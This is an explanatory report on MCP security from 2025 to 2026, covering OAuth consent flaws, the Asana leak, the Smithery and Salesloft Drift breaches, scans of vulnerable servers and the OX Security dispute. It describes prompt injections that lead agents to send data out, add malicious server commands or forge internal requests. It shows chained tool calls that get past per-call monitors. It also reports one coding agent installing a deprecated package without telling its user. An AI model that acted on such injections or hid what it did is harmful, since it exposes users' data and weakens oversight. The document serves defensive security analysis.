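PKCE and audience checks don't prevent this attack. PKCE stops someone from using a code stolen from another client's login, but here the attacker started the login and knows the secret. The audience check passes because the token is for the proxy.

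The June rules require a proxy with a shared client ID to get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before it contacts the other company. The proxy keeps a list of the clients each user has approved. When the employee clicks the link, the attacker's client isn't on the list, so the proxy shows its own consent page before step 4. According to the guide, the page must display the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the result. If the employee declines, the browser never reaches the storage service, so the cookie has no effect.

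The details are easy to get wrong. A proxy that records only that a user has consented, and not to which client, recreates the original problem. The proxy also has to stop other websites from embedding the consent page invisibly and tricking the user into clicking on it. The user still has to read the page, because dynamic registration lets an attacker give a client the name of a well-known assistant, and the unfamiliar address may be the only warning.

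A shared identity is a problem for administrators too. According to Asana's documentation, customers could only allow or block its beta server as a single application, so their choice applied to every assistant that used it. In the second version, administrators can block one assistant and leave the others connected.

### The Asana leak

Asana's beta server was also an early example of the risk when customers share a server. On June 4, 2025, Asana discovered a bug that could have shown one organization's data to MCP users in another. UpGuard (2025), a security company that published parts of Asana's notice to customers, reports that the bug had apparently existed since the release on May 1. The exposed data could include projects, teams, tasks and other types of objects that the user's own permissions covered.

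Asana told customers that this "was not a result of a hack", and UpGuard found no indication that attackers had exploited the bug or that anyone had viewed another organization's data. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers were affected. That number probably measures possible exposure, because Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the server.

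Asana took the server offline, fixed the code and began notifying customers on June 16. The server returned the next day, but Asana had reset all connections, so customers had to reconnect by hand. Asana also asked them to review what they had accessed and delete anything that belonged to somebody else.

SANS's *NewsBites*, a newsletter from a security training organization, attributes the leak to incomplete enforcement of access controls. Better tokens would not have fixed this, because a user could log in properly, present a valid token and make an ordinary request, and the server could still return another company's tasks. Checking the token establishes who is calling, but the code that fetches the data must also check whether that caller may see each record.

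The bug lasted about five weeks. A monitor that looked only at incoming requests would have found nothing wrong, but one that compared the owner of each returned record with the caller's organization could have caught it on the first bad response. Software can run this check on every call, and it is one of the few in this field that don't require guessing anyone's intentions.

### November 2025: who the client is, and how much it may do

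The third revision, of November 25, 2025, addressed the weakness of dynamic registration. Its changelog recommends Client ID Metadata Documents, which use a web address as the client's ID (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The developer publishes a short file at that address with the client's name and the addresses that may receive authorization codes. When a client asks for access, the authorization server fetches the file, checks that the ID inside matches the file's address, and sends the code only to an address the file lists.

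An attacker can still choose any name, but can't publish a file on another company's website. The attacker in the proxy example would have to use an ID at a domain they control, and an authorization server could block that domain or show it to the user. The project deprecated dynamic registration in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though it remains available for older systems.

The new method is weaker for programs on a user's own machine. The sample file in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) lists local addresses for receiving authorization codes and doesn't require the client to authenticate. A malicious program on the same computer could present the client's ID and wait for the code at one of those addresses. Authorization servers also now fetch web addresses supplied by unknown clients, so they need the same protection that clients do against being directed to internal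 addresses.

The other main change concerned scopes, the permissions attached to a token. A server can now tell a client which scopes a request needs, such as permission to read files, and the client can ask for more when a later task requires them. This reduces what a thief or a misled model can do with a token, though it doesn't prevent theft. But if the server gives no guidance, the client asks for every scope the server lists. Asana's MCP applications don't use scopes. One approval covers every tool on the server, including any that Asana adds later, within the user's existing permissions.

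Asking in stages also produces more consent screens, which people may stop reading, as they do with approval prompts. Parecki had warned in April that employees would face a huge number of them as every AI tool sought access to every application, and proposed that a company's IT administrator grant access for everyone. One informed person would then decide, but would know even less about what an employee wanted from the agent at a given moment.

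Authorization remained optional in all three revisions, so researchers had to scan servers to find out what share used OAuth.

### What a valid token can't show

The mail server in the meeting example could follow all these rules and still send the contract to a stranger. The token is genuine, unexpired and issued for that server, and the employee allowed this client to send mail, so under the rules the server should accept the call.

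OAuth records that a user once allowed a program to perform a type of action. The employee may have agreed weeks earlier, with different emails in mind. Narrower scopes that withheld permission to send mail would have stopped the attack, but many people want an assistant that can send mail. The GitHub attack of May 2025 would have passed the authorization checks for the same reason.

Stolen tokens cause a similar problem. The June rules warn that a thief's requests "appear legitimate to resource servers", and Asana's guide states that everything an agent does through MCP appears as the action of the user who authorized it. The log may therefore show the same name whether the employee requested an action, a stranger's note prompted it or a thief carried it out.

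Monitoring has to rely on other evidence, such as a recipient the employee has never written to, a contract search right after the agent opened an invitation, or a sudden rise in the number of files read. Authorization makes this easier, because a monitor can detect unusual account activity only if the server reliably identifies the account and client that made each call.

Short expiry times limit how long a thief can use a stolen token, but operators still need to monitor for misuse. Asana's access tokens expire after an hour, and a thief can't renew them without the separate refresh token. But a server that handles a million calls a day receives about 42,000 in that hour, and the thief may need to make only a few dozen.

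## 2025: hosted connector platforms and the Smithery flaw

A company can store the tokens its MCP servers need for outside services on machines it runs, or pay a hosted connector platform to handle logins, storage and renewal. One such platform manages more than a million connected accounts, according to Composio's *Packaged proof*, a page written for prospective customers.

### One call through a platform

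Suppose a developer sells an assistant that summarizes email and uses Composio to reach its users' mailboxes. Composio's *Authentication* describes how those users connect. The first time a user asks for a summary, the agent posts a link in the chat. The user follows the link, logs in to Gmail and grants access. Composio stores the resulting OAuth tokens under an ID the developer has chosen for that user and renews them before they expire, so the user normally has to grant access only once.

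O'Leary (2026), in *Two questions every security review asks us*, a post on Composio's blog, traces what happens on each later call:

1. The agent or the developer's application sends a request with a Composio API key, which works for one project, the developer's workspace on the platform.
2. Composio checks the key and works out which organization, project and user the request belongs to.
3. It checks whether the rules for this session allow the tool, and renews the user's token if necessary.
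4. It starts a container, an isolated environment that exists only for this call. It decrypts the token and attaches it to a request to Gmail.
5. Gmail answers, Composio passes the result back, and the container disappears.

The model never receives the token, so a prompt injection can't make the model reveal it. An injection can still make the agent misuse its access, so Composio enforces permissions in code. If an administrator has disabled deletion, the agent can't delete anything, even if a malicious email instructs it to. Composio leaves developers to filter sensitive data out of results and to ask a person for confirmation before irreversible actions.

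The developer's application, rather than the model, tells Composio which user a session is for, so an attacker can't trick the model into naming someone else. But the platform has to trust whoever presents a valid platform key, so anyone who steals a key that can open sessions could presumably name any user in the project. The automation company Zapier warns of a similar risk with its connection tokens, which it offers for AI clients that can't log in through OAuth. The tokens are long-lived, and anyone who holds one can run the tools on its MCP server and read the results.

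### Where the secrets are

Composio encrypts stored tokens with a separate key for each project, and encrypts those project keys with a master key held in Amazon's key management service, so a thief who copied only the database could not read the tokens. Composio stores its own API keys only as hashes, so nobody can recover them from the database. Arcade.dev, another platform, also keeps tokens in an encrypted vault, and describes a token store as "a high-value target".

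Encryption at rest protects only the stored copies of tokens. Requests to Gmail require the decrypted token, so the platform's software must be able to decrypt tokens at any hour without human approval. An attacker who controls that software can use it to decrypt tokens without stealing the master key.

Secrets are also exposed in transit because, although encryption protects them on the network, the program at each end has to read them. Some of these secrets are shared by a whole company. Anthropic's instructions for connector developers include an option in which an organization's owner enters one API key, and Claude sends it with every call from anyone in that organization. The outside service can't use that key to tell employees apart.

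Secrets also accumulate in logs. By default, Composio keeps the full content of requests and responses for up to a year, including the emails that pass through a mail tool. Customers can turn this off for new calls, but existing logs stay until they expire.

The container for a single call holds one user's token. Other parts of a platform have a much larger blast radius:

| Component | What an attacker who controls it could reach |
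|---|---|
| Service that renews tokens | The renewal credentials of every OAuth connection |
| Software that authorizes and routes calls | Any account, by making calls through the platform |
| Hosting account that can run code on the servers | Secrets that pass through those servers |
| Systems that build and deploy the software | All of the above, by changing the code |

Composio closed one other route on April 22, 2026, when it announced that its API would always withhold the tokens of connections that use its own OAuth applications (Composio, 2026). Until then, a project setting had controlled this, so in some projects a platform key could also have exported the tokens themselves. O'Leary describes the design as it stood in September 2026, after attackers had breached Composio and the AI company Context.ai that spring.

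### The case for one platform

Without a platform, developers often keep API keys in configuration files on their laptops. The security company GitGuardian found that most MCP servers reach outside services with fixed, long-lived keys rather than OAuth. Companies also tend to give these keys too many permissions. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report from Google's incident response business Mandiant, gives the example of an integration that only needed to read logs but could also delete stored data. A platform can hire specialists and maintain separate keys for each project, which a small team probably can't.

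When a platform fixes a flaw, every customer gets the fix at once, and security checks can spread just as fast. In April 2025 the registry Smithery added a vulnerability scanner that covered all of its MCP servers, according to Invariant Labs' *Announcing our partnership with Smithery* (2025). Operators working separately would each have had to hear about the scanner and install it.

A single log also lets investigators see everything an employee's agent did through the platform, in the mailbox, the code repository and the sales database. An administrator can forbid deletion for every agent in the company with one rule. When an employee leaves, the company can list that person's connections in one place and remove them.

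But when a customer deletes a connected account, Composio stops making calls through it and, by default, doesn't ask the outside service to revoke the token. A thief who had already copied a Gmail token could keep using it. To prevent this, the customer has to request revocation, and the outside service has to support it.

### The case against, and expected loss

One fault in a shared platform can expose every customer, including those who made no mistakes. Mandiant describes attackers in 2025 who targeted software vendors because a vendor's stored tokens gave access to all its customers' systems and bypassed their firewalls and login checks.

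Expected loss is a way to weigh this danger against the advantages. Here it means the probability of a breach in a given year, multiplied by the number of accounts the breach exposes. Take 1,000 companies with 50 connected accounts each. They can run 1,000 separate servers or all use one platform. The probabilities below are purely illustrative and assume that the platform's specialists halve the chance of a breach:

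| | 1,000 separate servers | One platform |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in each place | 50 | 50,000 |
| Chance of a breach per year, in each place | 2% | 1% |
| Expected breaches per year | 20 | 0.01 |
| Expected accounts exposed per year | 1,000 | 500 |
| Accounts exposed in one breach | 50 | 50,000 |

The platform has half the expected loss, but its one possible breach is a thousand times larger. In general, if *n* customers have *a* accounts each, and the yearly chance of a breach is *q* for a separate server and *p* for the platform, the expected losses are

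separate servers: *nqa*  
platform: *npa*

The platform therefore has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is smaller than *q*, regardless of how many customers it has. But the size of a single breach, *na*, grows with every new customer.

The losses behind these averages would follow very different patterns. The separate servers would suffer about 20 small breaches in a typical year. If the breaches were independent, they would expose more than 2,000 accounts in total in fewer than one year in 10,000. The platform would expose no accounts in 99 years out of 100 and all 50,000 in the remaining year. The chance of at least one such year in a decade is about 10%.

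In this example, a single company does better by joining the platform, because its own yearly risk falls from 2% to 1%. The disadvantage appears only when many customers lose their credentials at once, because the outside services then have to replace thousands of tokens in a few days and every victim needs investigators in the same week.

The result depends on the assumptions. An attacker will put more effort into reaching 50,000 accounts than 50, and if that raised the platform's yearly risk to 3%, its expected loss would be 1,500 accounts a year, more than the expected loss from the separate servers. But separate servers often share code, so a flaw in a popular library could expose many of them together, and each operator would have to install the fix. The example also assumes that a breach of the platform exposes every account. If internal barriers limited it to a tenth of them, the expected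 loss at a 1% risk would be only 50 accounts a year.

### Smithery, June 2025

Besides running its catalog, Smithery hosts MCP servers that developers would otherwise have to run themselves. To have a server hosted in 2025, a developer submitted a repository containing the server's code and a configuration file. Smithery packaged the code on its build machine and ran the result on computers rented from the cloud company Fly.io. GitGuardian found a flaw in this process while studying the hosted servers for another project.

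The configuration file specified which folder to package, but Smithery didn't check that this folder was inside the submitted repository, a type of flaw called path traversal. GitGuardian's researchers submitted a server and specified the folder one level above the repository, which was the home directory of the account that ran the builds. The build process copied the directory's contents to a place where the researchers' own build instructions could read them and send them out. The researchers' first build produced a list of the files, and another produced the contents of one file, which included a Fly.io token.

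Smithery's build machine used the token to log in to Fly.io's registry, which stores packaged software. Fly.io uses the same type of token for the registry and for the interface that controls running machines, so only a token's permissions limit which of the two it can access. Smithery's token could access both. The researchers could use it to list an organization's 3,243 apps, most of which were hosted MCP servers and the rest parts of Smithery's own infrastructure. They also ran a harmless command on one of the hosted servers and confirmed that they had full administrator rights there.

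The researchers recorded traffic arriving at a hosted server and found a client's request containing a readable API key for the Brave search service. Encrypting stored keys would not have protected this one, because the client sent it with the request. GitGuardian concluded that the same method could have exposed the secrets of thousands of clients, for hundreds of services. An attacker would have had to record traffic on each server and wait for clients to send their keys. An attacker could also have changed what the servers returned and sent prompt injections to the agents that used them.

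Smithery responded quickly, as GitGuardian's timeline shows:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 10 | GitGuardian discovers the path traversal |
| June 13 | GitGuardian completes its demonstration and reports it, and Smithery acknowledges the report |
| June 14 | Smithery deploys a partial fix and replaces the exposed token |
| June 15 | Smithery deploys the complete fix |

GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. French (2025), in *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers*, also reports no sign of malicious use. GitGuardian's account, published in October, doesn't give the date the flaw first appeared, so it's unclear how long the exposure lasted.

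Because the servers were hosted on one platform, one company closed the hole for about 3,000 of them within two days of the report, which 3,000 separate operators could hardly have done. But hosting them together also meant that one unchecked setting and one token with too many permissions put them all at risk. The scanner Smithery added in April could not have been expected to help, because it examined the hosted servers and the flaw was in the system that built them.

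The fix also would not have protected keys that an attacker had already copied. Smithery's current documentation describes credentials that customers can store and use but never read back, and short-lived tokens that restrict an application to one user's connections. These measures make credentials harder to extract through the normal interface, but they would probably not stop someone with administrator rights on the machines that use those credentials.

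### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Two months after Smithery's fix, attackers stole data on a large scale using OAuth tokens stored by another company, Salesloft. Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. The tokens let Drift reach its customers' accounts at other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Drift wasn't an MCP platform, but it stored its customers' credentials in much the same way.

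Salesloft hired Mandiant to investigate and published the findings in what is now Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code from it and added a guest user. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens. In September, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into either system. Mandiant's final summary partly explains the route. It mentions stolen GitHub access tokens, a search for secrets, and the theft of secrets from the settings of running programs.

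Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts from August 8 to 18. Austin Larsen told Cybersecurity Dive that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". The attacker also read email in very few Google Workspace accounts.

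Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, reconstructed the theft in detail (Cloudflare, 2025). The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12 with the stolen credential. Over the next few days, the attacker counted the records, studied how the support team worked and looked up the limits on automated requests. On August 17, the attacker used a single bulk job to copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. The attacker then deleted the job to hide it, but Cloudflare found traces of it in the remaining logs.

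The attacker searched the stolen data for more credentials, so the damage could have spread further than a count of exposed accounts would show. Cloudflare searched the cases stolen from it and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them.

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, so central revocation worked as its supporters would expect. But the known thefts had ended before the revocation, and Cloudflare didn't hear about the problem until August 23. Customers who had connected other services with API keys had to cancel each key themselves. Salesloft at first believed that only customers who used the Salesforce connection were affected, but on August 28 Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

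The stolen tokens were valid, but the requests came from network addresses that Drift didn't use. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of addresses, and that they should treat a successful login from anywhere else as suspect. An outside service that enforced such a list could have blocked the thefts without judging the content of any request. This check would have been much less useful against someone with Smithery's Fly.io token, who could have sent requests from the platform's own machines.

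### Dividing the store

GitGuardian and the Drift attacker both started with systems that developers use to write or build software. Mandiant describes a similar path in other 2025 breaches, where an access token from a developer's computer opens a code repository, the repository contains keys to the company's cloud account, and the cloud account holds its customers' tokens. Encrypting the token store well won't help much if a forgotten key in the code gives access to the software that decrypts it.

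Mandiant recommends giving each integration its own short-lived credential with only the permissions it needs. If Smithery's token had worked only for the software registry, GitGuardian could not have used it to control the running servers, though an attacker might still have been able to tamper with the stored software. Mandiant also recommends tokens that work only for a client that can prove it holds a matching secret key. An attacker who copied such tokens from a database could not use them elsewhere, but one who controlled the platform's software could still use them from the platform.

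Composio offers a stronger form of separation, in which a small program in the customer's own cloud decrypts the credentials with keys that Composio doesn't have. A thief who copied Composio's database could not read the credentials, and the customer could disable them all by revoking one master key. If 200 of the 1,000 companies in the example did this, a theft of the platform's stored tokens would expose 40,000 accounts instead of 50,000. Each of the 200 would have to protect and maintain its own copy of the program. An attacker who took over the rest of the platform might still be able to send calls through the program until somebody noticed.

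## 2025 to 2026: what scans of public servers found

Outside hosted platforms such as Smithery, thousands of developers publish or run MCP servers independently, and nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers can study the security of these servers by reading their published code or contacting the ones that are on the internet.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined code. Li and Gao (2025) analyzed registry entries, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contacted live servers to check their login requirements. The figures below for these four studies come from summaries by Padilla and by Kraishan (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026), who each also carried out a survey. The other two surveys are *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro, and *Agent Smith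 in Action* (2026), by Zha, Li and colleagues, whose analysis software is called SCAN-MCP.

| Survey | Date | Population | Method | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | June 2025 | 1,899 open-source repositories | Automated code analysis | 7.2% contained general vulnerabilities |
| Li and Gao | October 2025 | 67,057 entries in six registries | Pattern matching | 833 vulnerable servers |
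| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | 7,973 live servers | Check of login requirements | Most lacked OAuth |
| *VIPER-MCP* | May 2026 | 39,884 repositories | Tracing untrusted input through code | Code paths open to injection |
| Oliveira and Fiser | Undated, with 2025 data | About 19,000 repositories | AI agents, then manual review of a sample | 93 confirmed flaws, extrapolated to 600–1,650 |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 640 live servers, 414 tested | Active probing | 68 reportable vulnerabilities, 91.8% without OAuth |
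| Kraishan | September 2026 | 21,643 registered servers, with code for 14,353 | Pattern matching and comparison of versions | About 7.6% with a serious weakness |
| Zha and colleagues | November 2026 | 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools | Code analysis assisted by language models | 27,123 reports, of which 124 of 150 checked were real |

### Two percentages that measure different things

The 7.2% and 91.8% figures measure different things, so they are not rival estimates of how insecure MCP is. Hasan and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities in code that anyone can download, some of which runs only on its user's own machine, where a server has little need for OAuth. Padilla counted live servers that did not use one particular login method, OAuth, regardless of the quality of their code.

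A public weather server with sound code and no login counts only toward the 91.8%, and its owner may be right to leave it open. A customer database server that uses OAuth but pastes a caller's search terms straight into a database query would count only toward the 7.2%.

Kraishan searched code for settings that leave a server open to the network, such as disabled authentication, and found them in 9.6% of servers. This share is far below 91.8%, partly because many servers in the registry are packages that people install locally. Only about a third of the registry's version records list a remote address.

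### How many reported flaws are real

Oliveira and Fiser showed how much checking can reduce a count of vulnerabilities. Their first AI agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities in about 19,000 repositories. A second pass, with the same model and a more critical prompt, left just over 15,000. The researchers drew 2,287 of these at random and gave them to an agent built on a different model, which kept 438. They reviewed the 438 by hand and judged 93 exploitable, or 4.1% of the sample.

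The researchers estimate that 600 to 1,650 repositories contain exploitable vulnerabilities, with a best estimate of about 770. They got 770 by applying the 4.1% to 19,000 repositories, but 4.1% is a share of reported flaws. Applied to the 15,000 reports from the second pass, it gives about 610 flaws, probably in fewer repositories because some contain several. The number of flaws could also be higher, since nobody reviewed the 1,849 reports that the last agent rejected. If that agent missed 40% of the real flaws, the researchers' worst case, there would be about 1,000.

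Zha and colleagues ran SCAN-MCP on 100 servers sampled from their collection, tested its 150 reports in an isolated environment, and reproduced 124 of them. That is more than one confirmed flaw per server on average, compared with about four per hundred repositories in Trend Micro's best estimate.

Different definitions probably explain much of this gap. Zha and colleagues assume an attacker who can already call the server's tools, and they count an unrestricted tool for running commands as a vulnerability. Oliveira and Fiser did not count missing authentication as a flaw. They also rejected reports that ignored the context, such as a report that an attacker could change a database that the server already let callers change. They rejected more than half of the 438 reports for such reasons. Whether a tool that runs any command is a feature or a vulnerability depends on who can call it, which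 is often impossible to determine from the code alone.

The choice of scanner also matters. Zha and colleagues tested four alternatives on the same 100 servers:

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 191 | 70 |
| mcp-scanner, from Cisco | 2 | 0 |
| A language model reading the raw code | 126 | 64 |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 |

A survey of these servers could have confirmed anywhere from zero to 124 flaws, depending on which scanning software it used. SCAN-MCP had the best precision, but it missed 43 confirmed flaws that AI-Infra-Guard found. Most of the 27,123 reports from the full collection are unchecked, and Zha and colleagues warn against treating them as a count of real vulnerabilities. They collected the servers between April and July 2025, more than a year before they published.

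About 31% of those reports involve several tools in combination. In one confirmed case, a server had one tool that saved files and another that ran commands. The second tool checked the text of each command and rejected dangerous ones. An attacker could use the first tool to save a script containing a forbidden command, then have the second tool run the script. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 of the 20 such combinations in their sample, and none of the 19 worked when the researchers called only the last tool. A monitor that judges each tool call separately could therefore approve every step of these attacks.

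Kraishan measured the precision of a simpler scanner, which looks for 31 suspicious patterns in code. A manual check of 294 findings confirmed 56%. Precision was 93% for dependencies without a fixed version but 17% for command injection, which is possible only if a caller's text can reach the operating system. The scanner found serious weaknesses in 11.1% of servers, or about 7.6% after correcting for false alarms. This is close to the 7.2% that Hasan and colleagues found, but the two results don't confirm each other, because most of Kraishan's figure comes from servers left open to the network. Kraishan cautions that differences between published rates may be due as much to how researchers tuned their detectors as to the servers they studied.

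### Padilla's 640 live servers

Padilla searched for live servers in eleven sources, including certificate records, code repositories, MCP registries and services that scan the whole internet. Software then sent each candidate address the message that normally opens an MCP session, and counted it as a confirmed server only if it gave a valid reply. Four runs between July 15 and 24, 2026 confirmed 640 different servers, about 3% as many as the 21,000 that the scanning company Censys had found in May.

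This procedure inflated the OAuth figure. Servers that required a login before doing anything returned an error, so Padilla did not test them, which excluded many of the best-protected servers. The 91.8% (380 of the 414 tested servers) applies only to servers that exchange messages without a login, and the share among all remote MCP servers is probably lower.

A server without OAuth may still check its callers another way, such as with an API key. Padilla recorded this separately in the third run and found that 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) let anyone call tools without a credential. This is a better estimate of how many reachable servers were completely open. The other 77% were not necessarily secure, because some servers that Padilla reported to their maintainers accepted fixed tokens that were empty or easy to guess.

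Servers that require no authentication are most dangerous when their tools are powerful. On the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that required no authentication and whose names or descriptions suggested that they ran operating system commands. One server can offer many such tools, so the number of affected servers may be far lower than 687. In the third run, 41 servers received Padilla's highest severity rating.

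Padilla checked the most likely flaws by hand and reported 68 to the servers' maintainers. At publication, 19 were public and the other 49 were under a 90-day embargo. One of the reported flaws was an SQL injection in a document search tool, which Padilla confirmed from the size of the response without reading the documents. Another was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address that the attacker can't reach directly. Padilla directed a tool to the internal address where Amazon's cloud issues credentials, and the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. Padilla concludes that the server could reach that address, but the delay suggests only that it tried, since a request that timed out would also have been slow.

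The surveys differ on tool poisoning. Padilla's software flagged 47 of the 414 servers for it, in a category that also includes servers that changed their tools during a session without notice. Padilla warns that such counts rest on rough signals and may change. Kraishan found no cases in the code of 14,353 servers, but the search patterns match only overt wording, and because they never matched anything, how well they detect real attacks is unknown. Poisoning as blatant as the 2025 demonstrations is apparently rare in the official registry, but the search would probably have missed disguised instructions.

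### Gone within three days

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 (41.6%) no longer replied as MCP servers on July 24. Many were probably temporary, such as previews of unfinished software, automated test runs or programs on developers' laptops. A server whose owner had since added a login would also have counted as gone, because it would have answered the opening message with an error. A disappearance is therefore weak evidence that anyone fixed a flaw.

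The servers with the highest severity rating lasted longer. Only 9 of the 41 (22%) disappeared, and a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Padilla suspects that these servers support real work, which would make them harder to switch off and more valuable to an attacker.

This turnover makes it harder to warn people. By the time a researcher has confirmed a flaw and found the owner, the server may have moved to a new address while still running the same code. A company that blocks dangerous servers by address would have to keep updating its list.

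### Silent drift

A server can also change what it offers while staying online under the same name. To study this, Kraishan downloaded the whole official MCP Registry in August 2026. It held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version's description, software packages and remote addresses with those of the next.

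Of these servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of the fields. In 40.6%, the server kept its identifiers but its meaning or destination changed, which Kraishan calls a silent change. About nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had reworded their description, and some of those edits may only have corrected a typo. The more serious cases are the 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their name but moved a remote address to a different host.

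Kraishan thinks most of the 370 were routine migrations. But if an attacker took over a developer's account and redirected the server, the registry entry would look the same. If a security team approves a remote server by name and that name later points to a different host, a client that looks up the address again will send its requests to a machine the team never reviewed.

Among servers that made such changes, the median time from first publication to first change was less than a day. Many developers were probably correcting a new listing, but a review done at publication could still be out of date within a day.

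The census can't count rug pulls, because the registry doesn't store the descriptions of individual tools. A server could rewrite all of them without changing anything Kraishan measured. The 40.6% therefore misses some of the most dangerous changes, and it also includes many harmless edits. To catch changes to the fields the registry does store, Kraishan recommends that clients pin each server's host and packages. The registry could also require fresh consent when a server's host changes.

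Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious weakness. Kraishan suggests that both may reflect poor development practices. However, the comparison doesn't adjust for code size, and larger servers gave the scanner more to flag. Popularity was a poor guide to safety, because a repository's number of GitHub stars showed almost no correlation with its number of findings.

### Abandoned servers

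Some servers are risky because they no longer receive updates. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Glow Labs study of transcripts in which AI coding agents had installed or suggested outdated MCP servers. In one case, a developer asked for a GitHub server, and the agent chose an old example server from Anthropic instead of GitHub's current one. The package name apparently came from the agent's training data in 98% of the sessions, and the user had asked for the old package by name in the rest. The study covered only sessions that involved an outdated server, so it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake.

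The maintainers archived the old servers in May 2025. Glow Labs found four severe flaws in them, including one in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. A prompt injection can make that server start any program on the user's machine instead of the browser. The maintainers closed the report as out of scope because they no longer update the code. Glow Labs had seen no attacks that used the flaws.

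People and automated systems have downloaded these packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. One machine can download a package many times, so this isn't a count of users. Security teams may not notice the packages, because the agent launches them on demand without adding them to a project's dependency list and the flaws aren't listed in the public vulnerability catalog. A deprecation warning may not help either. In one session, the agent looked up the package, found that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user.

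Pinning a server's version blocks security fixes too, so a team that pins its servers needs to know when a maintainer stops supporting them.

### April 2026: a flaw or intended behavior?

A host starts a local server by running a command from its settings. Anthropic's software kits for MCP run whatever command they receive, and the host finds out only afterward whether the command started an MCP server. In April 2026, the security company OX Security described this as a critical flaw in MCP's design. According to the company's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the flaw affected more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 instances in total.

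The danger arises when an outsider can influence the settings. LangFlow, an open-source AI tool owned by IBM, let anyone who could reach its web interface add a local server, and OX Security found 915 copies on the public internet. In the code editor Windsurf, a prompt injection could make the agent add a malicious entry to the settings file, and the editor ran the command in that entry without asking the user. OX also ran commands on six commercial platforms. Vendors had patched three of the ten vulnerabilities OX listed.

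OX says that it repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the protocol, and that Anthropic called the behavior expected and left developers to check their inputs. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a competing product, quotes Anthropic's January reply: "we believe that this design does represent a secure default." The post adds that Anthropic later updated its documentation to advise caution with local servers.

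Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that the kits do not try to protect the host from a malicious local server because such a server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The policy also states that the connection to a local server is not a sandbox, and that anyone who needs isolation has to provide it. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, the security company ARMO similarly argued that running a local server is no more dangerous than installing a software package.

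These arguments are convincing when the user has chosen the server, but weaker in OX's examples, where somebody else chose the command. LangFlow's operators, for instance, never decided to run a stranger's program. Anthropic says that in such cases developers must keep outside input away from the settings. So the dispute is mainly about whether the kits should make it harder for developers to let that input through by mistake.

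### Testing both sides

The surveys can't confirm OX's estimate of 200,000 because the flaw OX reported is in hosts, and the surveys studied servers. Padilla also deliberately excluded local servers. flyingpenguin reports that OX had confirmed 7,374 public servers. Censys found about 21,000 MCP addresses in May, but a search of the public internet misses copies running inside companies. OX also cites more than 150 million downloads, but a downloaded kit is vulnerable only if an application passes it a command that an outsider can influence.

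Trend Micro's review partly supports Anthropic. Oliveira and Fiser rejected some findings about local servers, reasoning that an attacker with direct access to one already has a more serious way in. But they also say this assumption can fail, because an attacker who redirects an application's requests to a malicious language model could use a vulnerable local server to get into the user's private network.

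OX Security's best evidence is that developers of many products made the same mistake, even when they knew about the risk. Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, permitted only certain commands and removed special characters. OX got around this in one step because one of the permitted programs could run other commands. This also weakens one of OX's proposals, a list of permitted commands in the official kits. Many local servers start through that program, so the list would probably have to include it.

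A more promising proposal from OX would have the kits run only complete commands that the developer has defined in advance, unless the developer turns on an option marked as dangerous. This would warn developers as they make the mistake, though it wouldn't make a malicious server safe. It probably wouldn't have protected Windsurf's users, because an editor that lets people add any server would need that option. For such editors, the better safeguard is to show the user the exact command and ask for approval before running it. According to Cantina, MCP's guidance already calls for transparency, explicit consent and sandboxing when an application sets up a local server.

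A similar pattern emerged in remote servers in autumn 2026. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each fixed a request-forgery flaw in an MCP server. Each server accepted an address or path from an agent and sent a request without checking where it would go. An attacker who influenced the agent, for example through prompt injection, could make the server send requests to internal systems. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported all five flaws, having predicted in May that teams with no shared code would make this mistake if the problem was structural.

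The flaw seems to affect a small share of servers, though some of them belong to large, well-funded organizations. Kraishan found unchecked outgoing requests in about 1% of servers after correcting for false alarms. Padilla's software flagged possible request forgery in 7% of the servers it tested, but Padilla had not verified all of those flags. The five cases don't show how common the flaw is, because the researcher who found them was looking for them.

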